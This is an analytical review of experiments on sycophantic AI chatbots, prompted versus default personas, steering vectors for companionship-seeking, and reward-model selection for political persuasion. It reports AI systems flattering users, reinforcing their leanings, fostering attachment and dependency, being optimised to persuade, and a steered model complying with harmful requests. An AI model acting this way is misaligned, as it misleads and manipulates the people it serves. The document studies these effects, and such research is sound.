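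Batista and Griffiths tested whether the default and confirming arms were equivalent. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than a chosen bound, rather than a difference of zero as in an ordinary significance test. They set the bound at half the standard deviation of the default arm's results, which was 11.9 percentage points for discovery. The 90% confidence interval for the difference in discovery ran from −3.4 to 8.2 points, which is within the bound, so the two arms passed the test.

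But 11.9 points is a very wide bound when only 5.9% of the default group found the rule. A persona with a discovery rate of 17%, almost three times as high, would still fall within it. The observed rate for the disconfirming persona, which was meant to be the opposite of sycophantic, also falls within the bound, although the uncertainty around it extends further. For the agreeable persona, the 90% interval for the difference from the default runs from about −1 to 12 points, just past the bound. The study therefore doesn't show whether the agreeable persona matched the default or differed from it.

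The results for confidence are more convincing. The confirming persona raised confidence 4.1 points more than the default did, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.159), and the two arms passed an equivalence test with a bound of 11.3 points. This bound is also wide, at about twice the default model's effect. But the disconfirming persona was 26 points from the default and the random triples were 62, so the default is clearly near the confirming persona on this outcome.

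Even closely matching results would not show that the two chatbots behaved alike. Batista and Griffiths infer from participants' results that the default model picked examples to fit people's guesses, but they don't report how often its triples fitted. After 2-4-6, a model might offer 8-10-12 because it is the obvious continuation, whatever the participant had guessed. This would mislead most participants in the same way, even though the model was not deferring to them. A researcher could check by giving the model different guesses after the same opening triple and seeing whether its next triple changes.

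Batista and Griffiths list several possible causes. The model may treat a request for help as a request for verification, or training on human approval may have taught it to agree. It may also favor examples that keep the conversation consistent with what the user believes. Only the second is the disposition people usually mean when they blame RLHF for sycophancy. The cause may not matter for predicting the effect on players of this game, but it would matter for predicting what the model does in another task, because a habit of continuing number patterns would have no counterpart in a conversation about abortion.

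### Harmful in one task, inert in another

The two papers seem to conflict partly because they used different comparison groups. Rathje and colleagues compared the default model with a chat about pets, which gave people no political information. Batista and Griffiths compared it with chatbots that provided better evidence. They had no group that saw only 2-4-6, and few people in such a group would have answered only "even numbers", so the default model may have left people no further from the rule than they would have been without it. Its clearest effect relative to participants' starting point was the small 5.4-point rise in confidence (d = 0.24). Its fault was not giving people the kind of evidence that would have made them doubt their guess.

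The chatbot also had more control over what people knew in the game than in the political discussions. It supplied every triple in the game, and participants had held their theories for only a minute or two. Americans who discuss gun control have usually heard the arguments for years, so a few more from a chatbot should change little. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that political beliefs may be harder to shift. They also suggest that the effect could be stronger in politics, because developers train models heavily to avoid giving offense there. The null result for the unprompted GPT-4o does not support that second idea.

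Default models may also select evidence differently in the guessing game and in political conversations. When a player proposes a rule, another example that fits it can look like a helpful answer. When a user raises a contested political question, an assistant may instead give the standard arguments on each side or report what experts think. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) reports that the data editor of the Financial Times has argued that AI tends to steer users towards mainstream consensus and expert judgment. If default models do differ between the two settings in this way, a persona that supplies one side's facts would represent them fairly well in the guessing game but poorly in politics. A researcher could test this by counting the facts for and against the user's position in conversations with default models, and then checking whether people's opinions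 follow that balance.

The papers also used different models, with GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the political conversations and GPT-5.1 in the game. The "default" chatbot is whatever version a developer has released, so a result for one version may not hold for the next.

A brief experiment may miss the conditions in which a default model is most sycophantic. Researchers at Penn State found that models mirrored users' political views more when they could accurately infer those views from the conversation's context. A new user's first few messages may reveal much less than months of stored conversations. The unprompted arm of the political experiments therefore provides direct evidence about short conversations with new users, but an assistant that can infer its user's politics could have a larger effect.

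## Thirty economic decisions: a prompted bot compared with 102 deployed models

The political conversations and the guessing game each covered a narrow range of subjects, so the default model's effect may have depended on the choice of subject. Conlon and Schwardmann instead tested sycophantic advice on 30 decisions, such as how much to invest, save or give away. They took the decisions from a set that Enke and colleagues had assembled in 2025 for another purpose, so they couldn't pick decisions that favored a particular result.

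In March 2026, 1,510 American adults each made ten of the decisions. They made about a third of the decisions with no chat, a third after talking to a baseline chatbot, and a third after talking to a chatbot prompted to be more sycophantic. Half of the chats ran on GPT-4o and half on GPT-5.2. The researchers also tested 102 other models on the same decisions so they could compare the strength of both experimental bots with that of deployed models.

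### One decision from start to finish

In this version of the dictator game, a participant has $3 and can send any part of it to a stranger. The researchers double whatever the participant sends, but there is a 10% chance that the doubled money is lost. After answering two comprehension questions, the participant indicates whether they are leaning toward "Send little or nothing" or "Send a substantial amount".

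In the no-chat condition, participants go straight to the final decision. In the other two, a chat window opens with a ready-made message that describes the decision and their leaning. Participants can edit this message before sending it, but only 14% did. The conversation lasts two and a half to four minutes. Participants then set a slider to the amount they want to send, and say how certain they are that the right amount is above or below $1.50. Those who chatted also rate how useful and enjoyable the chat was and say whether they would like the same chatbot again.

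Most of the decisions involved real money. At the end, the researchers picked one of each participant's ten tasks at random and carried out the decision if it was a paid one. Paid decisions are a stronger outcome than the stated intentions and attitudes measured in most experiments on sycophancy.

### What the two bots were told

The baseline chatbot also had a system prompt, which told the model to have a friendly conversation about the user's decision and to keep replies to about two sentences. The prompt didn't mention agreeing or disagreeing, so the baseline counts as a default model for sycophancy, although the word "friendly" may have made it more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann wrote the prompt to imitate consumer products such as ChatGPT. To check this, they rated ChatGPT's replies to the ready-made opening messages in the same way as the baseline's, and they report that the two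 were similar in style and level of sycophancy.

The more sycophantic bot had the same prompt plus one sentence telling it to help users "feel confident in the way they're leaning" and in their reasons. This is milder than the prompt for Naveed and Fain's hard persona, which was told to look for reasons the user might be right and to back down if the user objected, since the user probably knew better. But mild wording doesn't guarantee a mild persona, so the researchers had to measure how sycophantic the replies were.

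They listed 201 considerations that might come up across the 30 decisions and sorted them by which choice each one favored. In the dictator game, the fact that the money doubles favors sending more, and the chance of losing it favors sending less. Claude Sonnet 4 then read each conversation and recorded which considerations the chatbot had raised. The main measure is

supporting share = considerations for the user's leaning / all considerations raised

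If a chatbot gives a generous participant two reasons to send money and one to keep it, its supporting share is 67%. The supporting share averaged 61.9% for the baseline and 77.3% for the prompted bot.

Four research assistants rated 160 of the conversations to check Claude's automated ratings. They agreed with Claude on 79% of judgments about whether the chatbot had raised a consideration, and with one another on 73%. On a nine-point agreeableness scale where 5 is neutral, they gave the prompted bot about 7.0 and the baseline about 5.8, so they found the default model only slightly agreeable. Claude gave the baseline a higher score of 7.5.

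### How the comparison arm changes the result

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether a chat pushes people further in the direction they were already leaning by comparing the final choices of people who started with opposite leanings. Suppose that without a chat, people who lean towards generosity send $2.00 on average and the others send $0.80. If the averages after a chat are $1.90 and $0.90, the gap has narrowed from $1.20 to $1.00, and choices have converged. If the gap grows, they have diverged. To combine the 30 decisions, the researchers expressed every choice in standard deviations, a measure of how much choices varied among people who had no chat.

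Without a chat, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations. The table shows how the chats changed it. The second row shows the same calculation for participants' confidence that the higher of the possible choices was right.

| Change in the gap (standard deviations) | Baseline vs no chat | Prompted vs no chat | Prompted vs baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | −0.216 | −0.033 (not significant) | +0.183 |
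| Confidence | −0.072 | +0.120 | +0.192 |

The baseline chatbot narrowed the gap between people leaning towards the higher choice and those leaning towards the lower one by about a fifth. The first group's choices moved down by 0.11 standard deviations and the second group's moved up by 0.10. The prompted bot left the gap almost unchanged.

Comparing only the two bots would suggest that sycophancy makes people's choices diverge, which is true of the extra sycophancy the prompt adds. Comparing only the prompted bot with the no-chat group would suggest that sycophantic AI has no effect on choices. Only the comparison between the baseline bot and the no-chat group shows the effect of consulting something like an ordinary assistant, which is to make choices more alike, the opposite of what critics of sycophancy fear.

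The prompted bot was an even worse stand-in when the outcome was confidence. Compared with no chat, it made people more confident in their initial leaning, while the baseline made them slightly less confident. The baseline's effect loses statistical significance after adjustment for differences among tasks and participants, but it shows no sign of an increase. An experimenter who used only the prompted bot would therefore have attributed to ordinary assistants an increase in confidence that the baseline didn't produce.

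None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the default model's own sycophancy. The baseline gave people information as well as agreement, and the experiment had no bot that gave the same information neutrally. Such a bot might have narrowed the gap by more than 0.216. The effect of the trained disposition would be the difference between that bot and the baseline. Researchers can only estimate this difference by extrapolating from how the results change with the supporting share.

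Part of the convergence may also be an artifact of three yes-or-no decisions. Someone who leans towards cooperating with a partner, for example, can only keep that choice or reverse it, so even random changes of mind bring the two groups closer together. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those choices with people's certainty about them, the baseline's effect shrank from −0.216 to −0.141 but was still clearly different from zero.

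### Why a sycophantic chatbot brought people together

The best explanation is that the baseline gave people useful information along with its agreement. On tasks with a correct answer, it reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Convergence was also greater in conversations where the chatbot made more checkable claims, given the same number of supporting considerations.

Two conversations about a group fund illustrate the difference. Each participant had $3, and the researchers multiplied contributions by 1.2 and split them equally among three people. Both participants were leaning towards contributing little. The baseline told one of them that each dollar contributed would return only 40 cents to the giver but that the group would gain overall, and it suggested a moderate contribution. That participant gave $1.61. The prompted bot told the other that past disappointments with people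 were a valuable guide and that it was fine to put one's own finances first. That participant gave nothing. These two examples were selected from about 10,000 conversations, but they show how a chatbot can be agreeable and still give people a reason to change their minds.

The supporting share was the best predictor of the effect on choices, followed by ratings of agreement and then ratings of flattery. This fits the political experiments of Rathje and colleagues, where the facts a chatbot selected affected opinions more than its validation did.

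Conlon and Schwardmann also considered whether the flattery had backfired by making people suspicious. If it had, the more sycophantic bot should have produced more convergence, but it produced less. Extra time to think is also an unlikely explanation, because the effect was no larger for decisions people spent longer on.

### The same sentence in two models

The averages hide a large difference between the two models.

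| Change in the gap in choices | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline vs no chat | −0.171 | −0.261 |
| Prompted vs no chat | −0.118 | +0.054 (not significant) |
| Prompted vs baseline | +0.053 | +0.315 |

The sycophantic sentence changed GPT-5.2's effect about six times as much as GPT-4o's. With GPT-4o, people's choices still converged significantly after a chat with the prompted bot, and the difference from the baseline could be due to chance. With GPT-5.2, the convergence disappeared. The two baselines did not differ significantly, so most of the contrast comes from how the models responded to the added instruction, which GPT-5.2 may have followed more closely.

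A researcher who copied this prompt from a published experiment and ran it on a newer model could therefore get a considerably stronger or weaker persona, even if the two models affected people similarly without a persona prompt.

### How the bots compare with 102 other models

To find out whether the baseline was typical, the researchers sent the 60 ready-made opening messages, one for each leaning on each decision, to 102 other models from 17 developers. Claude rated the first replies. All 102 models raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. Seventy-five (73.5%) were less sycophantic than the baseline, and all 102 were less sycophantic than the prompted bot.

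The baseline is therefore a reasonable stand-in for current models, though somewhat more sycophantic than most. If greater sycophancy reduces convergence, a typical model might bring people's choices slightly closer together than the baseline did. The prompted bot's results show what a much more sycophantic assistant might do. The bot does not represent any deployed model in the comparison, even though its only extra instruction was to help people feel confident.

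This is a broader check than Cheng and colleagues' comparison of their advice bot with two default models, but its measure can miss sycophancy. About 27% of replies contained no consideration on either side, and the researchers counted these as perfectly balanced. A reply such as "Great choice!" would score 50%, although it is plainly sycophantic. The separate ratings of agreement and flattery partly address this problem, and the prompted bots scored higher than every other model on those too.

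The check also covers only first replies, which appear to exaggerate the difference between the experimental bots. In first replies, the baseline was 23 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration when that consideration favored the user's leaning, compared with 66 points for the prompted bot. Over whole conversations, the figures were 29 and 59, so the difference fell from 43 points to 30. Deployed models might, like the baseline, become more one-sided as users explain their reasons, which would bring them closer to the prompted bot than they are in their first replies.

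Another limitation is that the 102 models ran under the experiment's baseline prompt, which is one short, friendly instruction. The comparison therefore doesn't show how the finished products behave with their own system prompts and stored memories of the user. The only evidence on how the products behave comes from replies collected from one of them, ChatGPT.

### What participants preferred and what experts expected

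Companies might make their assistants as sycophantic as the prompted bot if users wanted that, but participants in this experiment slightly preferred the baseline. On five-point scales, they rated the prompted bot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again, a difference that was only marginally significant. The choice of model mattered more, with participants rating GPT-5.2 more useful than GPT-4o by 0.18 points.

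Like Naveed and Fain's results on satisfaction, this suggests that people don't want more agreement than a default model gives. Cheng and colleagues found more demand for their sycophantic bot, but only relative to a disapproving one. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have set sycophancy close to the level users like best, which would be unsurprising for models trained on human approval.

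The researchers also surveyed 249 experts, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science, giving them a description of the experiment and a chatbot similar to ChatGPT. Of these experts, 84.7% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, and 82.3% predicted that if it was, it would make people's choices diverge. Only six predicted the actual pattern, in which a sycophantic chatbot makes choices converge even though sycophancy itself makes them diverge.

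The survey asked experts to assume that the chatbot was sycophantic but didn't specify how much, so some may have imagined one more blatantly sycophantic than the baseline. That can't fully explain their error, because even the prompted bot did not make choices diverge. They may also have underestimated how much useful information a sycophantic chatbot provides, which is easy to do when the evidence comes from experiments without a no-chat group.

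### Discounting flattery that people expect

People may also correct for the flattery they are used to, much as employers discount top grades from a school that gives them to everyone. Conlon and Schwardmann offer this as one possible reason for the convergence and give a simple model of it.

Two users begin with different estimates of the best choice, μ_up and μ_down, and the gap between them is Δμ. The AI has its own estimate, s. It adds an amount β when talking to the user who leans up and subtracts β when talking to the user who leans down, so β is its level of sycophancy. Users can't observe β, but they know the typical level, β̄, and correct for it. Each user then takes a weighted average of their own estimate and the corrected advice, giving the advice a weight of w:

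choice of the user leaning up = (1 − w) × μ_up + w × (s + β − β̄)

choice of the user leaning down = (1 − w) × μ_down + w × (s − β + β̄)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the new gap. Subtracting the old gap, Δμ, then gives the change:

change in gap = w × [2(β − β̄) − Δμ]

Users subtract the sycophancy they expect, so only the unexpected part pushes people apart. If the AI is exactly as sycophantic as users expect, β − β̄ is zero and the gap narrows by w × Δμ, however large β is.

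The experiment's results can illustrate this formula. If users expected the baseline's level of sycophancy, then w × 1.028 = 0.216, so w is 0.21. To reduce the convergence to 0.033, the prompted bot must have exceeded users' expectations by about 0.44 standard deviations. Choices would start to diverge once the excess passed 0.51, half the original gap, so by this estimate the prompted bot was about 85% of the way to that point.

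If the account is right, prompted personas have a problem that matching their strength more carefully wouldn't solve. Participants who think they are talking to an ordinary chatbot discount an ordinary amount of flattery, so any flattery the prompt adds affects them in full. The flattery that a default model acquired in training might have almost no effect, because people have learned to expect it. A researcher who found that a prompt doubled a model's sycophancy therefore couldn't assume that the original sycophancy affected people as much as the added sycophancy did. If every assistant became as flattering as the prompted bot, people might in time learn to discount that too.

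The evidence for discounting is suggestive. After baseline chats, the gap narrowed by 0.287 among people who used AI at least weekly and by 0.066 among the rest, which is consistent with the model if regular users know better what to expect. But regular users also found the chats more useful, so they may instead have given the advice more weight. The baseline affected people who named sycophancy or flattery as a drawback of AI no differently from others. This is hard to reconcile with deliberate discounting, although people might discount flattery without thinking about it.

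Other research suggests that discounting is incomplete. Chandra and colleagues simulated users who knew that a chatbot might be sycophantic but had to work out how sycophantic it was. These users learned to be skeptical and fell into delusional spirals much less often than naive users, but sycophancy still made the spirals more common. In these simulations, users could also quickly detect a very sycophantic bot. Conlon and Schwardmann's model leaves out this possibility: its users never revise their view of the bot, and more sycophancy always has more effect. A strong persona could therefore overstate a default model's influence if people don't notice the persona, or understate that influence if they do.

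*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* raises a different doubt. It suggests that people may find sycophancy harder to discount than misinformation because sycophancy concerns their view of themselves. A participant choosing between a savings account and a stock fund has little self-image at stake, so results from these economic decisions may not apply to sycophancy.

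### From economic tasks to personal ones

Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may have stronger effects on matters tied to people's identity or ego. The baseline's convergence was −0.070 (not significant) on decisions with a moral or social side, such as giving money away, and −0.159 on the others. This pattern is consistent with their caveat, but the two figures don't differ significantly, so it is unclear whether convergence is weaker on moral questions.

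Participants exchanged only about nine messages with a chatbot that remembered nothing about them, and they could earn a bonus for staying engaged and on topic. The results may not hold for people who use the same assistant for months.

An assistant may also have less to offer in a personal conflict. On most of the 30 tasks, it could do a calculation or point out a neglected risk without relying on the user's point of view. In a quarrel between friends, it usually has only one friend's account, so it has less independent information to offset its agreement with that friend.

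## Companionship-seeking AI: setting the strength of a trait with steering vectors

The sentence Conlon and Schwardmann added to their prompt changed GPT-5.2's effect on people far more than GPT-4o's, so a prompt's wording is a poor guide to how strongly it will affect people. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) set the strength of a trait without a prompt, by changing the numbers a model computes while it reads and writes. The trait was relationship-seeking. A chatbot with this trait jokes, expresses emotion, claims to have had experiences, confides in users and signals that it cares about them.

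They rejected prompting because they wanted to adjust the trait's strength by any amount and to keep participants from talking the model out of the trait during a month of conversations.

### How the vector works

Each layer of a language model passes its activations on to the next layer as lists of numbers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add at one layer:

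new activations = old activations + λ × v

Here v is the vector and the multiplier λ sets how strongly it is applied. At λ = 0, Llama-3.1-70B behaves as its developer released it. In the trials, λ = +1 gave the most relationship-seeking version and λ = −1 gave the coldest and most formal. Changing λ does not change the model's weights or the text it reads.

To find v, the researchers had three language models write thousands of situations, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one. This produced 15,896 training examples. For each pair of replies, the training method computes

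margin = log [p_v(warm) / p(warm)] − log [p_v(cold) / p(cold)]

where p is a reply's original probability and p_v its probability once the vector has been added. If the vector doubles the probability of the warm reply and halves that of the cold one, the margin is log 2 − log ½, or 1.39. Training adjusts v to raise the margin. About half the time it subtracts v instead and adjusts it to lower the margin, so that one vector works in both directions. Kirk and colleagues trained vectors at many layers and chose one at layer 31, which raised relationship-seeking steeply at little cost to coherence.

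The method adapts a technique that developers use to train a model's weights on preferences, so the way the vector is made is closer to post-training than to prompting. But the preferences came from a rubric that always rated the warm reply higher. Real users might reward warmth after a bereavement and brevity when they ask for a recipe, and a model trained on their ratings could learn to adjust its warmth to the situation.

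### Checking the dose

In a calibration study, 297 people rated and ranked conversations at different values of λ. Ratings on six scales, such as cold to warm and tool to friend, rose linearly with λ, while coherence ratings showed no significant trend.

This check was necessary because stronger steering doesn't always produce more of a trait. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered a smaller Llama model towards 50 behaviors. As they increased the multiplier, the target behavior strengthened and then faded, and the replies eventually became incoherent. If that had happened here, people might have disliked the strongest bot only because its replies were incoherent. The straight line in the calibration study makes this unlikely for multipliers between −1 and +1, the range used in the trials.

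The evidence that vectors control the strength of a trait better than prompts do is weaker. Kirk and colleagues wrote persona prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o at levels meant to correspond to values of λ. One unit of λ raised automated ratings of relationship-seeking by 2.39 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.83 for the equivalent change in Claude's prompt and 0.78 in GPT-4o's. The larger effect gives steering a wider range but doesn't show that it allows finer control, and the two methods were tested on different models. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that extraversion rose steadily with intensity under prompting, steering and fine-tuning. Researchers can therefore vary a trait by degrees with prompts too, though they have to write and test a new prompt for each level.

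Vectors had a much clearer advantage over prompts when simulated users asked the bot partway through a conversation to change its style, for instance to "act more like a tool". Prompted bots shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on the ten-point scale, while steered bots shifted by less than 0.25. However, the steered bots in this test ran at λ = ±1.5, a stronger setting than any used in the trials.

This resistance keeps participants in their assigned condition, but it makes the steered bot less like a deployed assistant. The unsteered Llama model complied with these requests about as easily as the prompted bots did, so a user can override a trained disposition by objecting to it. People who found the steered bot too familiar could not change it this way, which may have contributed to the strongest version's low ratings.

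### A month of conversations at five doses

The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults and assigned each to one of five values of λ: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Participants talked to their bot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal topics and half debated government policy. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

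The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones. All the scales run from 0 to 100.

| Outcome of the four-week trial | Seeking minus avoiding | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | +7.4 | Yes |
| Engaging | +5.4 | Yes |
| Helpful | +0.2 | No |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Yes |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | Yes |
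| Seeing the AI as more of a friend than a tool | +14.5 | Yes |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Yes |

The effects did not always grow with the strength of the trait, which these averages don't show. Engagement, attachment, seeing the AI as a friend and wanting AI companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. The trial had only three arms at or above λ = 0, so it can't locate the peak precisely.

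People rated the relationship-seeking bots 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones after the first session, but only 4 points more engaging after the twentieth. Ratings of the seeking bots fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the avoiding bots rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing of this gap came from people warming to the avoiding bots rather than tiring of the seeking ones.

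Sadness at the end of the week's conversations grew by about 1.9 points a week across all arms. It grew faster at higher values of λ; the published coefficients imply roughly 2.4 points a week for the seeking bots and 1.5 for the avoiding ones. Most of the growth in attachment therefore occurred regardless of which version of the bot participants used. Much of it also appeared in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. For 23% of participants, liking fell while sadness rose. The researchers call this pattern a signal of dependency, although their main classification counts any fall or rise, however small. The relationship-seeking bots had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

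In the one-session trial, relationship-seeking had no significant effect on people's intention to seek AI companionship a month later or on whether they chose to spend time saying goodbye to the bot. In the four-week trial, it affected both. Participants weren't randomly assigned between the trials, so differences between them are only suggestive. The comparison is still relevant because most experiments with prompted personas involve one short chat, when a friendly bot is most appealing and its effect on attachment has had no time to develop.

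### Placing 100 models on the same scale

To find out which steering strength (λ) best matches the assistants people use, the researchers collected replies to 100 test prompts from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. GPT-4.1 scored these replies for relationship-seeking, and scored the steered Llama model's replies at each value of λ in the same way. A model's position on the scale is the λ at which the steered Llama gets the same score. For example, if the steered Llama averaged 5.0 at λ = 0 and 6.2 at λ = 0.5, a model that averaged 5.7 would be at about λ = 0.29.

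Scores rose by 0.95 points a year over the period. The median model released in 2025 was at λ = 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.39. No participant talked to a bot at that dose, which falls between two of the arms. Kirk and colleagues describe current models as closest to the dose with the greatest impact, but 0.27 is only slightly nearer to 0.5 than to 0, and the interval includes values nearer to 0.

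When the response is curved, a comparison between extreme arms can badly misstate the effect of such a model. Take an invented curve for engagingness relative to the default Llama:

difference = 10λ − 4λ² − 8λ³

It peaks at λ = 0.5, as the real results did. Its seeking and avoiding arms differ by 6 points, which is close to the reported gaps for engagingness and likeability.

| Comparison on the invented curve | Difference in points |
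|---|---|
| Both seeking arms vs both avoiding arms | +6.0 |
| λ = 1 vs λ = −1 | +4.0 |
| λ = 1 vs default Llama | −2.0 |
| λ = 0.5 vs default Llama | +3.0 |
| λ = 0.27 vs default Llama | +2.3 |

An experimenter who compared only a very friendly bot with the default would conclude that relationship-seeking puts people off, although the typical 2025 dose makes the bot more engaging. Comparing friendly bots with cold ones gets the direction right, but the measured effect is more than twice that of moving from the default to the typical dose. Most experiments with prompted personas test only one or two strengths of a trait, so they would miss the curved relationship between dose and engagement. Measuring several doses also lets researchers predict the effect of an untested dose, provided the score captures what matters to people.

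That condition is hard to verify because the scale matches models on their average score, so a model that jokes and one that claims to have had a difficult childhood could score the same. Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison with 102 models had the same limitation because it also measured strength and not fidelity.

### Is a steered model closer to a trained one?

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, under practical assumptions, a prompt could have produced almost none of the activations that steering produces, so steering is not simply a stronger form of prompting. Prompts could in principle be listed one by one, so they reach only isolated points in the continuous space of possible activations. Adding a vector moves the model off those points with probability 1. However, the proof concerns exact matches between activations, and participants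 see only replies. A steered model and a prompted one could have different activations and still write much the same text.

Some evidence suggests that training can work like steering. *Interim Research Report: Mechanisms of Awareness* describes a Gemma model fine-tuned to prefer risky or safe options. When the researchers confined the fine-tuning to a single component of the model, the learned change amounted to adding one fixed vector. They then trained a steering vector directly for the same behavior, and its cosine similarity with the first vector was only about 0.5. Two vectors can therefore produce the same target behavior while pointing in noticeably different directions, and they may affect other behaviors differently.

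Steering can also closely match the average strength of a trained trait. In *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), steering scored 9.60 on a personality benchmark and fine-tuning scored 9.61. But a self-interest vector raised that trait only from 7.7 to 20.8 out of 100 at the highest setting, which Feng and colleagues attribute to the model's safety training.

Two models can match on average and still behave differently on particular requests. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares a model fine-tuned on insecure code with the original model steered to misbehave. Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model misbehave in unrelated areas. In some examples, the fine-tuned model refused a harmful request and the steered one complied. The steered model's harmful replies also contained fewer traces of code. The researchers selected these examples, so we can't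 tell from them how often the two models differ.

### Quality and side effects

If steering damages replies in ways that training doesn't, participants may react to the damage. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two small Gemma models. The table shows results for four of them on the smaller model, with changes measured on scales from 0 to 2. The first vector method in the table is the most similar to Kirk and colleagues' method because it also learns from preferences.

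| Method | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Vector trained on preferences | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Steering at all layers, adjusted for each token | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

Replies steered with the preference-trained vector expressed the concept about as strongly as prompted replies did, but they strayed from the user's request much more often. Across both models, any steering method that had a stronger effect than prompting also had more side effects, and side effects generally grew with strength. This helps reconcile conflicting claims about which method is better. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that its best steering methods outperform prompting. The all-layer method in the table comes from that paper and does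 express the target more strongly than prompting, but it no longer comes out ahead when Yang and colleagues count side effects.

How well steering works also depends on how specifically the target behavior is described. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), a preference-trained vector scored 2.94 on the broadest descriptions of a behavior but 1.72 on the most specific ones, while prompting stayed near 3.0. A vector may therefore be adequate for general warmth but poor at reproducing a particular assistant's way of being warm.

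Kirk and colleagues' vector seems to have done little general damage. At steering strengths (λ) between −1 and +1, scores on most of 12 benchmarks stayed within 2–5% of the unsteered model's. Sycophancy was the exception, rising from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = +1.5. Participants with a more relationship-seeking bot probably also had a more sycophantic one, so the trial's effects can't be attributed to relationship-seeking alone.

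This side effect might make the steered bot more realistic, since fine-tuning models to be warm also makes them more sycophantic. But steering and fine-tuning may have different side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviors changed the others in three models. The effects were widespread and often asymmetric. For example, increasing one behavior could increase a second, while increasing the second reduced the first. To use a steered bot in place of a trained one, researchers would need to compare the two on the intended trait and on related traits, including sycophancy. For this trial, that would mean comparing the Llama model at λ = 0.27 with several assistants near the 2025 median, on the same topics and over several turns, including turns when the user asks for less warmth.

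## Political persuasion and manipulation: the effects of prompts and of post-training

Kirk and colleagues compared prompting with steering only through automated ratings and simulated users. Research on political persuasion has measured how both prompts and training change a chatbot's effect on real people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 British adults.

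Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them of it, and then rated their agreement again. The chats averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The effects below are differences in average opinion between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

### What prompting added and what training added

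The researchers gave each chatbot one of eight prompts at random. The plainest instructed it only to be as persuasive as possible. Others prescribed a technique, such as telling stories, appealing to the user's moral values, or drawing out the user's views before arguing. The most effective prompt, which called for facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the plain instruction. The prompts about moral values and drawing out the user's views moved opinion less than the plain one.

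The researchers reused conversations from their first experiment as training data. They fine-tuned two Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive ones. They also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far people's opinions would move. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to move opinion the most.

| Change | Models | Gain in persuasion (points) |
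|---|---|---|
| Prompt asks for facts and evidence | All | 2.3 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | Llama | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Selecting replies with the reward model | Llama | 2.3 |
| Selecting replies with the reward model | Commercial | 0.6 |

Using a reward model to select among drafts raised the persuasive effect of the smaller Llama model (8 billion parameters) from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for selection to help much.

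### How selecting replies imitates RLHF

Hackenburg and colleagues classify reply selection as post-training, although it does not change the chatbot's weights and only determines which draft the user sees. Its results resemble those of RLHF because both methods favor high-reward replies among those the model would have given anyway.

The model in the earlier example affirms a user's poem 20% of the time before training, and affirmation earns the highest reward and a challenge the lowest. If the model drafts 12 replies and the user sees the one with the highest reward, that reply is affirming about 93% of the time, because the chance that none of the 12 affirms is 0.8¹², or about 7%. The user sees a challenge only if all 12 drafts are challenges.

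| Share of replies (%) | Challenges | Balances | Affirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Best of 12 drafts | 0.02 | 6.8 | 93.1 |
| Ideal RLHF with β = 0.325 | 0.5 | 6.4 | 93.1 |

RLHF with a fairly weak penalty would produce nearly the same mixture, and adding more drafts is like weakening the penalty further. But selection depends only on which draft scores highest, while RLHF also depends on how much higher it scores. Choosing among 12 drafts can make a rare reply at most 12 times more common, a limit that RLHF doesn't have. Real training can also depart from the ideal. That may be why, in Sharma and colleagues' tests, reinforcement learning and reply selection pushed one form of sycophancy in opposite directions despite using the same reward model.

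The persuasion experiments also differed from ordinary RLHF in that their reward predicted changes of opinion instead of approval. Selecting for that reward produced a bot optimized to persuade, which may behave differently from one that became persuasive as a side effect of learning to please people.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to change a small Llama model's weights. The model became more persuasive, even to listeners it had not trained with, but the listeners were other language models.

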